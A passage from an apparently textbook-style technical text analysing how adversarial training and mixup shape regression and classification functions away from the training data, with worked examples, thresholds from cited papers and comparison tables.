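For every $a$, the best $b$ is $0$. For $a$ between $0$ and $2$, the bracket equals $2-(1-\varepsilon)a$, which decreases as $a$ grows if $\varepsilon<1$. Above $a=2$ it increases. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the only minimizer is therefore $a=2$, $b=0$. Adversarial training removes the free weight without worsening the fit, whereas weight decay with $\lambda=0.01$ lowers $a$ to $1.98$. If $\varepsilon>1$, the bracket increases for all $a>0$, and the minimizer is $a=b=0$. Each example can then be perturbed into the region where the other's target applies, so predicting zero is the best compromise.

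Gradient descent takes time to reach the minimizer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, step size $0.1$ and the start $(0,\,0.5)$, it brings $a$ to $2$ in 13 steps, when $b$ is still $0.39$. Once the fit is exact, the adversarial loss equals $\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, so it acts on $b$ like weight decay with $\lambda=\varepsilon^2=0.01$. The rest of $b$ therefore disappears as slowly as it would under that weight decay, and early stopping can again leave part of the initialization in place.

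### When the fit survives

The identity between the adversarial loss and $\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ holds for any linear model that fits the data exactly. Among exact fits, adversarial training therefore prefers the one with the smallest weights, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, determine when this fit also beats every inexact one. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the $N$ input vectors are linearly independent and that there are more weights than examples. The minimum-norm solution then minimizes the adversarial loss exactly when

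$$\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N\max_i|\alpha_i|},$$

where the numbers $\alpha_i$ maximize $\sum_i\alpha_ig_i$ subject to $\lVert\sum_i\alpha_ix_i\rVert\le1$. The two inputs of STRIP are not independent, but a linear model learns the same thing from either one. If we drop one of them, the formula gives $\bar\varepsilon=1$, as above.

Ribeiro and colleagues also show that the zero function is a minimizer exactly when $\varepsilon$ is at least $\lVert\sum_ig_ix_i\rVert/\sum_i|g_i|$. In STRIP this threshold is also $1$, but in general adversarial training stops fitting the data exactly at a smaller $\varepsilon$. For the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ with targets $2$ and $1$, it fits both targets up to $\varepsilon\approx0.56$, shrinks the predictions between $0.56$ and $0.75$, and returns the zero function above that. The weight on the third coordinate, which is normal to the data,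 is zero for every positive $\varepsilon$.

Adversarial training does not always make a linear model more stable. In the earlier example of 100 perpendicular inputs of length 100 with targets $1$ and $-1$, both thresholds are $10$. At any smaller radius, adversarial training gives the same weights as ordinary gradient descent started from zero, so the model is equally fragile. Adversarial training helps when ordinary training would have kept random normal weights, because it replaces them with the minimum-norm choice.

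In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero as $\varepsilon$ dropped below $\bar\varepsilon$. Ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) approached an exact fit only gradually as its penalty went to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the threshold in four other settings, including one where the inputs were noisy observations of points in a low-dimensional subspace. The threshold usually rose with the number of features, which suggests that minimum-norm fits with more features resist larger attacks. However, according to Peng and Yang, earlier analyses of adversarially trained models with Gaussian inputs, including *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020), found that models with more parameters than examples can have the lowest ordinary risk but not the lowest risk under strong attacks.

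Below the threshold, the method also fits any noise in the targets. To limit prediction error with noisy targets, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/N}$ for attacks that are limited in how much they can change each coordinate. For large samples this radius exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, so the recommended method does not interpolate. Its advantage over the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, is that we can choose the radius without knowing the size of the noise.

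### The same rule in inverse problems

The thresholds have a practical interpretation in inverse problems, which involve recovering a signal from indirect measurements, as in tomography. In *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) split the signal into independent components. If the instrument records a component $u$ with strength $\sigma$, the measurement is $\sigma u$ plus noise, and the reconstruction multiplies this measurement by a learned weight $w$. Without noise, the right weight is $1/\sigma$, but when $\sigma$ is small this weight is very large and magnifies any noise.

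If an adversary can shift each measurement by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst squared error is $(|1-\sigma w||u|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$, which has the same form as in linear regression. Theorem 13 of Burger and colleagues gives the best weight:

| Radius | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon\le\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\lvert u\rvert$ | $1/\sigma$ |
| in between | between $0$ and $1/\sigma$ |
| $\varepsilon\ge\sigma\,\mathbb{E}u^2/\mathbb{E}\lvert u\rvert$ | $0$ |

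If $u$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the two limits are $0.5\sigma$ and about $0.67\sigma$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, adversarial training then leaves a component of strength $1$ untouched and discards one of strength $0.1$. At any positive radius, it gives weight zero to a component that is always zero in the training signals. This directly removes the off-subspace response that Laus and colleagues found in networks trained without weight decay, but the components here are fixed in advance, so the method does not have to discover the subspace.

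In classical theory, a method is a convergent regularization if its worst-case error tends to zero with the noise. Burger and colleagues prove that adversarial training has this property, averaged over signals, if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in step with the noise. For the attack that limits each component, this holds even when the new signals come from a different distribution than the training signals, provided both have finite variance. The result supports matching $\varepsilon$ to the disturbances expected in use. A fixed $\varepsilon$ permanently discards weak components, even when the actual noise is much smaller.

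### The choice of norm selects the extension

So far we have mostly measured the attacker's budget by the Euclidean length of $\delta$, but many experiments instead limit the change to each coordinate. The closed form of Ribeiro and colleagues covers any norm if we replace $\lVert w\rVert$ with the dual norm, which is the largest change in output that a perturbation of size $1$ can cause. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights if each coordinate can change by up to $1$, and the largest absolute weight if the sizes of the coordinate changes can add up to at most $1$.

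In the rotated version of STRIP, with inputs $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, every version of adversarial training fits the targets at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the learned functions differ away from these inputs.

| What the attack limits | Trained weights | Normal derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $(1.6,\,1.2)$ | $0$ |
| Change to each coordinate | $(2.5,\,0)$ | $-1.5$ |
| Sum of the coordinate changes | $(1.43,\,1.43)$ | $0.29$ |

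These are the three solutions that gradient descent, the diagonal network and Adam reached from zero, listed in a different order. Choosing a norm for the attack therefore selects among the same extensions, but explicitly. The second row is the best defence against its own attack, which can change its output by $0.25$ and the first row's by $0.28$. Against an attack of Euclidean length $0.1$, the first row is better, with a change of $0.20$ compared with $0.25$. A model trained against one kind of disturbance can therefore have a normal derivative that makes it more sensitive than necessary to another.

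The difference grows with dimension. If each of 784 pixels can change by $0.1$, the region around an image extends $0.1$ along a single pixel axis but $2.8$ along a direction that changes all pixels equally. So how far from $M$ the training constrains the function depends on the angles between the normal directions and the pixel axes. Ribeiro and colleagues also bound how much worse a minimum-norm fit performs under attack. When the fit minimizes the Euclidean norm and the attack limits the change in each coordinate, their bound contains an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for these images.

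Away from the two thresholds, the relation to standard penalties is close but not exact. For positive targets, centred inputs and small enough weights, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training also minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-g_i)^2+\Bigl(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*+\frac1N\sum_i|g_i|\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. With a limit on each coordinate, this gives the lasso solution for some penalty strength, and a limit on Euclidean length similarly gives ridge regression. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the weights from coordinate-limited training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's over a whole range of strengths.

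### Nonlinear models and the gradient penalty

For a nonlinear function, we can approximate $f(x+\delta)$ by $f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The linear argument then gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\bigl(f(x+\delta)-g\bigr)^2\approx\bigl(|f(x)-g|+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\bigr)^2 .$$

If $f$ fits the data on $M$, only $\varepsilon^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ remains. We can split it into a tangent part and a normal part:

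$$\varepsilon^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\varepsilon^2\lVert\nabla_Tf\rVert^2+\varepsilon^2\lVert\nabla_Nf\rVert^2 .$$

All perfect fits have the same tangent part, because they have the same values on $M$. The normal part is free, and the penalty is smallest when it is zero. For small $\varepsilon$ and the Euclidean norm, adversarial training thus favours functions whose normal derivative is zero on $M$. On CIRCLE with the features $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $x_1\lVert x\rVert^2$, it produces a function close to $\tfrac12x_1(3-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, which is the function that radial noise gave.

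Work on image classifiers usually penalizes the input gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the function. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), networks trained with such a penalty behaved very much like networks trained on attacked images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives the squared version of the penalty from an attacker who maximizes the loss $\ell$ minus $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2\lambda)$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input. To first order, this maximum exceeds the loss at the original input by $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$.

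This recipe does not work unchanged for regression. With squared loss, $\nabla\ell=2(f-g)\nabla f$, which is zero wherever the fit is exact. In STRIP, every model with $a=2$ has zero loss gradient at both inputs, whatever $b$ is, so the penalty does not constrain $b$. A penalty on $\nabla f$ itself avoids this problem.

The search for the worst input can fail for the same reason. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) describes the two usual search methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-size step, using only the sign of each component of the loss gradient. PGD, the attack from the experiments on longer training, takes several smaller steps. If the fit is exact and the search starts at the clean input, the gradient gives neither method a direction. Starting PGD from a random point in the ball avoids this problem.

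The first-order formula also fails when the gradient changes appreciably within a distance $\varepsilon$, and it can then overestimate or underestimate how much an attacker can change the output. If we add the ripple $0.5\sin(50(\lVert x\rVert^2-1))$ to $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ on CIRCLE, the ripple's normal derivative is $50$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula therefore predicts that an attacker can change the output by about $5$, but the ripple never exceeds $0.5$. If we add $100(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)^2$ instead, the normal derivative stays at zero and the formula gives the same result as without this term, but the prediction at $(1.1,0)$ rises from $1$ to $5.4$. Adversarial training with a thorough search would penalize this term, even though a gradient penalty would not.

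Training can produce functions on which a weak search fails in this way. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) discusses catastrophic overfitting, a failure of single-step adversarial training in which the loss surface becomes so curved that the single step no longer finds an input with high loss. The reported loss is then low even though the ball still contains large errors. Stronger searches need more computation, which is why there is interest in substitutes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search with a penalty on the network's response to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ in the directions that affect the network most.

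### Perturbing features instead of inputs

Kernel regression offers another way around the search, because a kernel model is linear in its features. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker move the feature vector $\varphi(x)$ by a length of up to $\varepsilon_K$. The inner maximum is then exactly

$$\bigl(|f(x)-g|+\varepsilon_K\lVert f\rVert_K\bigr)^2,$$

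and they minimize the resulting loss by repeated kernel ridge regression with changing weights on the examples. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\rho$, moving the input a distance $r$ moves its features by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/(2\rho^2)}}$, which is about $r/\rho$ when $r$ is small. If $\varepsilon_K$ is at least this large, the attacker's options include every input change up to $r$, so the new loss is an upper bound on the original one.

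But the attacker can also reach feature vectors that belong to no input, and this changes which function training selects. On CIRCLE with $\rho=0.5$, the minimizer for any $\varepsilon_K$ up to about $0.3$ is the fit with the smallest kernel norm, which has a normal derivative of $-0.37$ at $(1,0)$. A radius of about $0.3$ in feature space covers input changes of up to about $0.15$. Attacks on the inputs would favour a normal derivative near zero. The relaxed method guarantees a limit on the damage, but it selects the extension by the kernel's measure of smoothness.

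Ribeiro and colleagues also show that the method adapts to the noise level. With its default radius, it often predicted about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. Their error bounds are averages over the training inputs, so they do not cover accuracy off $M$. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) says the bounds behind earlier feature-space methods are often too conservative. For classification, it instead minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attacks on the inputs.

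### What a larger radius costs

A ball around a training input also extends along $M$, where the correct target changes. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $2\varepsilon$ apart, their balls touch at the midpoint. Since $f$ has only one value there, the errors for the two examples add up to at least $|g(x)-g(x')|$. If the target has slope $s$ between them, at least one of the errors is $s\varepsilon$ or more. This error accounts for almost all of the constant-normal extension's loss of $0.0053$ on CIRCLE, and it is also the source of the radius term in Peng and Yang's minimax risk.

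For a slowly varying target, this drawback hardly changes the fit. The prediction at $(1,0)$ has to fit all examples within $0.1$ of it, whose targets lie between $0.995$ and $1$. For a target with ten cycles around the circle, the examples within $0.1$ of a peak have targets between about $0.54$ and $1$, so the best compromise flattens the peak. At $\varepsilon=0.16$, the ball around each peak overlaps the ball around the next trough. The worst-case errors on the peak and trough examples then add up to at least $2$, and a function that is zero everywhere does no worse on these two examples. The radius therefore has to be small compared with the distance over which the target varies, even if the disturbances off $M$ are much larger.

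Curvature can bring together examples that are far apart along $M$. On a spiral whose neighbouring turns are $0.2$ apart, a target that increases by $1$ per turn may change very slowly along the curve. But at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the balls around facing points on two neighbouring turns meet halfway. The function has only one value there, so its error is at least $0.5$ for one of the two targets. Added noise can cause the same conflicts, but training then averages the conflicting targets, while the adversarial loss depends on the largest error in each ball.

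The adversarial objective doesn't constrain the function at points more than $\varepsilon$ from every training input, so we can add a tent of any height to a network outside all the balls without changing its adversarial loss. In the linear version of STRIP, training with $\varepsilon=0.1$ also fixes the prediction at $(1,\,0.5)$, but only because the two weights determine a linear function everywhere. A flexible network could be constant within each ball and take any value at that point.

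With few examples, this freedom begins close to the data. If the balls do not overlap, a flexible network can reach zero adversarial loss by returning $g_i$ throughout the ball around $x_i$. Its derivative at each training input is then zero in every direction, including along $M$, where the true slope may be large. Between the balls, the network must change from one target to the next, and the loss does not determine how.

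### Implicit bias within adversarial training

Many functions can minimize the adversarial loss, so the one that training finds still depends on the algorithm. Most of the theory concerns linear classification with logistic loss, where only the direction of the weights converges. In 2020, Li and co-workers proved that gradient descent with very small steps approaches a robust version of the maximum-margin classifier. Feng and Paudice extend this result to any constant step size. They also cite work from 2022 to 2025 on other linear networks and training methods.

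Their attacks change each coordinate by up to $c$, and their loss is

$$\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+c\lVert w\rVert_1}\bigr),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If some linear classifier separates all the attacked inputs, the direction of $w$ converges to the unit vector that maximizes the smallest value of $y_i\,w\cdot x_i-c\lVert w\rVert_1$. Take one of their examples, with inputs $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, both in the positive class, and $c=0.25$. Ordinary training leads to the direction $(0.89,\,0.45)$. Adversarial training leads to $(1,\,0)$, because an attacker can cancel the whole second coordinate of the first input.

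This bias depends on two norms. The attack contributes $\lVert w\rVert_1$, and gradient descent contributes the Euclidean norm of $w$. When the rotated STRIP is treated as a classification problem, $w$ ends up in the direction of $(0.8-c,\,0.6-c)$. At $c=0.1$, its normal part is about 2% of its tangent part. Adversarial regression with the same attack gave $(2.5,\,0)$, whose normal part is 75% of its tangent part. So the loss affects which extension training selects, even when the data and the attack are the same.

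Convergence to the robust direction is slow. After $t$ steps the remaining difference is of order $(\log\log t)/\log t$, and Feng and Paudice prove that this rate cannot be improved in general. They also prove that no step size guarantees a low adversarial loss within a given number of steps on every dataset. Their counterexample has one large coordinate and many coordinates smaller than the attack radius. The weights on the small coordinates should go to zero but keep overshooting it, and their combined effect keeps the loss high. The construction is extreme, needing about 286 million coordinates for $c=1$ and a budget of 65 steps, but its mechanism resembles the fitting of thin data in that the difficult weights belong to directions in which the data hardly vary.

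The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Feng and Paudice trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. In ordinary training, the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and stayed near that value. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downward. Small random perturbations of the data did not produce this decline, so the decline seems to come from the attacks and not just from the changing inputs.

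A small regression problem from the same paper suggests how adversarial training affects the function. The model is $f(z)=v(u+z)$, with trained numbers $u$ and $v$ and a single example, $z=0$ with target $0$. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without an attack, the model fits the example perfectly whenever $uv=0$. From the paper's starting points, ordinary training with a small enough step size ends with $u=0$ and $v\ne0$, so the function is $vz$, and the data don't determine its slope. With any positive attack radius, a minimizer must have $v=0$. The function is then zero everywhere for any value of $u$, so it doesn't depend on which minimizer gradient descent reaches.

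## How mixup constrains the function between data points

Adversarial training supplies labels in small balls around the training inputs, whereas mixup supplies them on the straight lines between inputs. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the method for classification and noted that generalizing it to regression is straightforward. At each training step, we draw two examples $i$ and $j$ at random and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. We then average the two inputs and the two targets with this weight and train on the result. With squared error, the loss is

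$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Bigl(f\bigl(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\bigr)-\lambda g_i-(1-\lambda)g_j\Bigr)^2 .$$

Mixup draws the weight $\lambda$ from the Beta distribution with parameters $(\alpha,\alpha)$, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=1$, all weights are equally likely. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $\lambda$ is almost always near 0 or 1, and mixup approaches ordinary training. As $\alpha$ grows, $\lambda$ concentrates at one half, and the network trains almost entirely on points near the midpoints. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that values from $0.1$ to $0.4$ improved accuracy and large values led to underfitting. The calculations below use $\alpha=1$ unless stated otherwise.

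Several pairs of training examples can produce the same mixed point $p$ with different labels. The mean squared error at $p$ is the variance of these labels plus the squared distance from the prediction to their average. The mixup loss is therefore minimized by predicting the average mixed label at each point, and no function can remove the variance. The loss includes only points on segments between two training inputs.

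These segments usually cover very little of the ambient space. For a data manifold $M$ of dimension $m$, a mixed point depends on two positions on $M$ and one weight, so the mixed points form a set of dimension at most $2m+1$. For the photographs of dogs and churches, whose estimated dimension was near 30, this set would have dimension at most about 61, in a space of at least 12,288 dimensions.

### Flat data and the circle

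In STRIP, mixing $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ gives the point $(2\lambda-1,\,0)$ with the label $2(2\lambda-1)$. Every mixed point lies on the line $y=0$, and its label is twice its first coordinate, so the model $ax+by$ fits all of them when $a=2$, for any $b$. Gradient descent also leaves $b$ at its starting value, because each mixed input is a combination of the original inputs.

Mixup does not constrain the function off a flat manifold, because a segment between two points of a flat space stays in that space. In a ReLU network, training with mixup therefore leaves the components of the first-layer weights normal to the manifold unchanged, and removing them requires something else, such as weight decay. On a curved manifold, mixup also leaves the function unconstrained in the normal directions into which the manifold does not curve.

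For linear regression, mixup changes even less. Let $r_i$ be the model's error on example $i$. The error on a mixed example is $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j$, and its mean square over all pairs and weights is

$$\tfrac23\,\langle r^2\rangle+\tfrac13\,\langle r\rangle^2 ,$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is the average over examples. If the model has a constant term, the best ordinary fit already has $\langle r\rangle=0$, so mixup has exactly the same minimizers as ordinary regression. Chidambaram et al. (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, prove a related result for classification: for a large class of linear models and linearly separable datasets, mixup leads to the same classifier as standard training. Adversarial training, by contrast, selects the exact fit with the smallest weights.

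On CIRCLE, mixup determines the function inside the circle. The target $\cos\theta$ equals the linear function $x_1$ on the circle, so a weighted average of two labels is the value of $x_1$ at the same weighted average of their points. All pairs that mix to the same point therefore give it the same label. If the data cover the circle, the segments between them fill the disc, and $x_1$ is the only continuous function on the disc with zero mixup loss. The function $x_1+c(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ has zero ordinary error for every $c$, but its mixup loss is $c^2/5$, or $20$ for $c=10$.

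Mixup does not constrain the function outside the disc. A ReLU network can follow $x_1$ up to the circle and then change its slope, so mixup fixes the normal derivative at $(1,0)$ only from the inside, where it equals $1$. Mixup also adds the assumption that the function is linear between data points, so if the true function were the constant-normal extension $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$, mixup would give the wrong value almost everywhere in the disc.

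### When the mixed labels disagree

Whether the labels on CIRCLE agree depends on the target. If the target is $\cos2\theta$ instead, the opposite points at angles $\theta$ and $\theta+\pi$ have the same label, so their midpoint, the centre, receives the label $\cos2\theta$. Over all such pairs, the centre receives every label from $-1$ to $1$.

The disagreement extends through the disc. On the circle, $\cos2\theta=x_1^2-x_2^2$. Interpolating this quadratic function along a segment with direction $\psi$ gives, at a point $p$ at distance $\rho$ from the centre, the label

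$$p_1^2-p_2^2+(1-\rho^2)\cos2\psi .$$

Segments in different directions through $p$ thus give labels spread over an interval of width $2(1-\rho^2)$. When we average over all segments through the point $(\rho,0)$, the minimizer is

$$f(\rho,0)=\frac{(1-q)(1+2q)}{1+q},\qquad q=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

| Point | Mixed labels | Mixup minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.9,\,0)$ | 0.62 to 1 | 0.74 |
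| $(0.5,\,0)$ | −0.5 to 1 | 0.20 |
| $(0,\,0)$ | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The minimizer of the mixup loss still fits the circle itself, but its loss is about $0.098$. The simple function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ has a loss of $0.100$, which is almost as low.

These figures assume data at every point on the circle. With finitely many examples, different segments cross only at isolated points, so a sufficiently flexible function can follow each segment's labels almost everywhere. Its mixup loss is close to zero, but it has to change abruptly near the crossings. Whether a network learns this function or the smoother average depends on its implicit bias and how long training lasts.

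### Manifold intrusion

Conflicts are more harmful when a mixed point lies on the data manifold, where a correct label exists. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They describe mixup as out-of-manifold regularization because requiring linearity along segments between examples of different classes narrows the set of functions that classify every input on $M$ correctly.

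Their Lemma 1 gives a limit of this idea. If a range of weights produces mixed inputs that lie on $M$, each input's true label is a single class, but mixup assigns it a blend of two. No function can fit both labels, so the model underfits. In their example, the average of a handwritten 1 and 5 looks like an 8, but its mixup label is half 1 and half 5.

Their remedy, AdaMixUp, learns how to mix each pair. One network receives two images and returns an interval of permitted weights. A second, the intrusion discriminator, learns to tell mixed images from original ones, and the first network adjusts its intervals to make this easy. Both train together with the classifier. Guo and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using a small convolutional network or a ResNet-18. Some of the test error rates, in percent, were:

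| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the data | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, reduced size | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

Mixup at its default setting did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, and AdaMixUp did better than both on all eight. Some differences are tiny ($0.52\%$ versus $0.49\%$ on MNIST is three test images), but those on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are substantial. Without the discriminator, AdaMixUp's error rose from $3.52\%$ to $3.83\%$ on CIFAR-10 and from $20.97\%$ to $24.75\%$ on CIFAR-100, which supports the explanation that intrusion causes part of the harm.

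However, the discriminator only checks whether a mixed image looks unlike the data, not whether its label is wrong. The learned intervals were also narrow. On CIFAR-10 the weight ranged on average from $0.484$ to $0.513$, so the classifier trained on about 3% of each segment, near the midpoint. The method therefore avoids intrusion partly by constraining the function in far fewer places.

In regression on flat data, we usually cannot avoid intrusion this way. Suppose the inputs fill the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and the target is $x^2$. Every mixed input also lies in the interval, and its label exceeds the correct one by $\lambda(1-\lambda)(x_i-x_j)^2$. At $x=0$, where the target is $0$, the mixup minimizer is $0.15$. With $\alpha=0.2$ it is $0.07$, and with very large $\alpha$ it approaches $0.33$. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a similar example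 with squared loss, in which the ordinary fit is not a stationary point of the mixup loss.

*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes favouring nearby inputs when choosing pairs to mix. In the example with target $x^2$, mixing pairs at most $0.1$ apart raises the label at most $0.0025$ above the target. But the same restriction nearly removes mixup's effect off a curved manifold. On CIRCLE, a segment of length $0.1$ reaches only $0.00125$ inside the circle, so the constrained region shrinks from the whole disc to a thin ring. This may explain an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues. Mixing random pairs gave an error of $4.24\%$, mixing each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave $4.98\%$, and ordinary training with the same weight decay gave $5.53\%$.

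Mixup can also distort the fit when only finitely many examples are available. Chidambaram et al. derive a closed form for the best classifier under the mixup loss. They use it to construct a dataset on which minimizing the mixup loss does not minimize the ordinary training error, and prove that it does under mild conditions on the data. For example, suppose the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have targets $1$, $0$ and $1$. Mixing the outer two gives the label $1$ on the whole interval between them, while mixing an outer input with the middle one gives labels close to $0$ near the centre. The average label just beside the centre is $\tfrac13$. Exactly at the centre, pairs that combine the middle example with itself have label $0$, so the minimizer drops to $0$ at that single point. A network that does not reproduce this drop misses the middle target.

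Because of these conflicts, the smallest possible mixup loss may be well above zero, so a high loss need not mean that training is unfinished. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns that training with mixup for too long can worsen predictions on new inputs.

### Mixup as a penalty on derivatives

Several papers explain mixup by expanding its loss around the training data. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) first rewrite the loss without approximation. The squared loss is linear in the label, apart from a term that does not involve $f$, so mixing two labels is equivalent on average to keeping one of them, chosen with probability equal to its example's weight. Mixup then amounts to moving $x_i$ a fraction $s$ of the way towards a random partner $x_j$ while keeping the label $g_i$, where $s$ follows a Beta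 distribution with parameters $(\alpha,\alpha+1)$.

Expanding to second order in $s$ adds three terms to the ordinary loss $\tfrac12(f-g)^2$. The first two are

$$R_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}s}{N}\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-g_i\bigr)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar x-x_i),$$

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}s^2}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(x_j-x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. A third term, $R_3$, contains second derivatives of $f$ multiplied by the errors $f(x_i)-g_i$. In all three terms, the derivatives are taken only along differences between training inputs. The expansion therefore agrees with the result for flat data, in which no penalty acts on the normal derivative.

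Reading mixup as a gradient penalty can still mislead. In STRIP, $R_2$ equals $a^2/6$, and adding it alone to the ordinary loss would lower the minimizer from $a = 2$ to $a = 1.5$. Adding $R_1 = -a(a-2)/3$ as well raises it back to $2$. The expansion is exact in this case, so mixup does not shrink the function at all.

On CIRCLE with target $\cos\theta$, the expansion favors the wrong extension. For functions that fit the circle exactly, $R_1$ and $R_3$ are zero, so only $R_2$ distinguishes them. It is $0.083$ for $x_1$ and $0.021$ for $\tfrac12x_1(3-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, which fits equally well and has no normal derivative. The actual mixup loss reverses this ranking, with a mean squared error of $0$ for $x_1$ and about $0.007$ for the other function. The omitted terms are not negligible even at small $\alpha$, because the ratio of the average of $s^3$ to the average of $s^2$ is $(\alpha+2)/(2\alpha+3)$,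 which is more than half at every $\alpha$. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate and true losses agreed closely when they trained a logistic regression and a small ReLU network on two interlocking half-circles, but this agreement does not ensure that minimizing the two losses gives the same function off the data.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, expand around different points. They rewrite mixup exactly as ordinary training on shrunken data with added noise. Every input and target first moves towards its average, by a quarter of the distance when $\alpha=1$, and then both receive random perturbations. The input perturbation for example $i$ has covariance

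$$\sigma^2(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\mathsf T}+\gamma^2\Sigma ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\sigma^2=1/48$ and $\gamma^2=1/12$. On flat data this noise has no normal component. On CIRCLE, the input $(1,0)$ moves to $(0.75,\,0)$ and receives noise with a standard deviation of $0.25$ along the radius and about $0.20$ along the circle.

Mixup changes the target together with the input, unlike the noise that He and colleagues deliberately add. On CIRCLE, the target changes by the same amount as $x_1$, so the expansion of Carratino and colleagues gives the function $x_1$ zero loss, as does the exact calculation.

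Their analysis also suggests a correction at test time. Since the model learned from shrunken inputs and targets, we shrink each new input in the same way and then reverse the shrinkage of the output. In the example with target $x^2$, this lowers the error at $x=0$ from $0.15$ to $0.09$. Carratino and colleagues report that transforming the test data improved accuracy and calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

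*Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization* (2020) argues that mixup limits how fast the gradient of the network can change. Its proof shows that the network's departure from linearity on a segment gives a lower bound on this rate. A low mixup loss makes the lower bound small, but the rate itself can still be large. On STRIP, $2x+100y^2$ has zero mixup loss, although its slope in the $y$ direction changes by $200$ per unit of distance.

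Zhang, Deng and colleagues also connect mixup to adversarial training. For logistic regression with weight vector $w$, their Theorem 3.1 shows that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate adversarial loss. The attack radius is proportional to the smallest value of $|\cos(w,x_i)|$ over the training inputs $x_i$. On STRIP, treated as classification with $a=2$, the radius is $0.33$ for $b=0$ and $0.065$ for $b=10$, so the guarantee weakens as the boundary tilts. The mixup loss is the same in both cases and therefore does not prevent the tilt.

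They also prove a lower bound on the radius that does not depend on the sample size, but it assumes that all minimizers make a sufficiently small angle with a positive share of the inputs. This assumption fails on flat data because $b$ is arbitrary there. Attack experiments are also consistent with a limited guarantee. In tests by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues on ImageNet, mixup lowered the error under the single-step attack FGSM from $90.7\%$ to $75.2\%$, but only from $99.9\%$ to $99.6\%$ under a ten-step version.

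### Variants for regression

Classification has few distinct labels, but in regression almost every pair of examples has different targets. C-Mixup, which Yao and co-workers proposed in 2022, favors pairs with similar targets. It pairs example $i$ with example $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{-(g_i-g_j)^2/(2h^2)}$, where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are their targets and a smaller $h$ favors similar targets more strongly.

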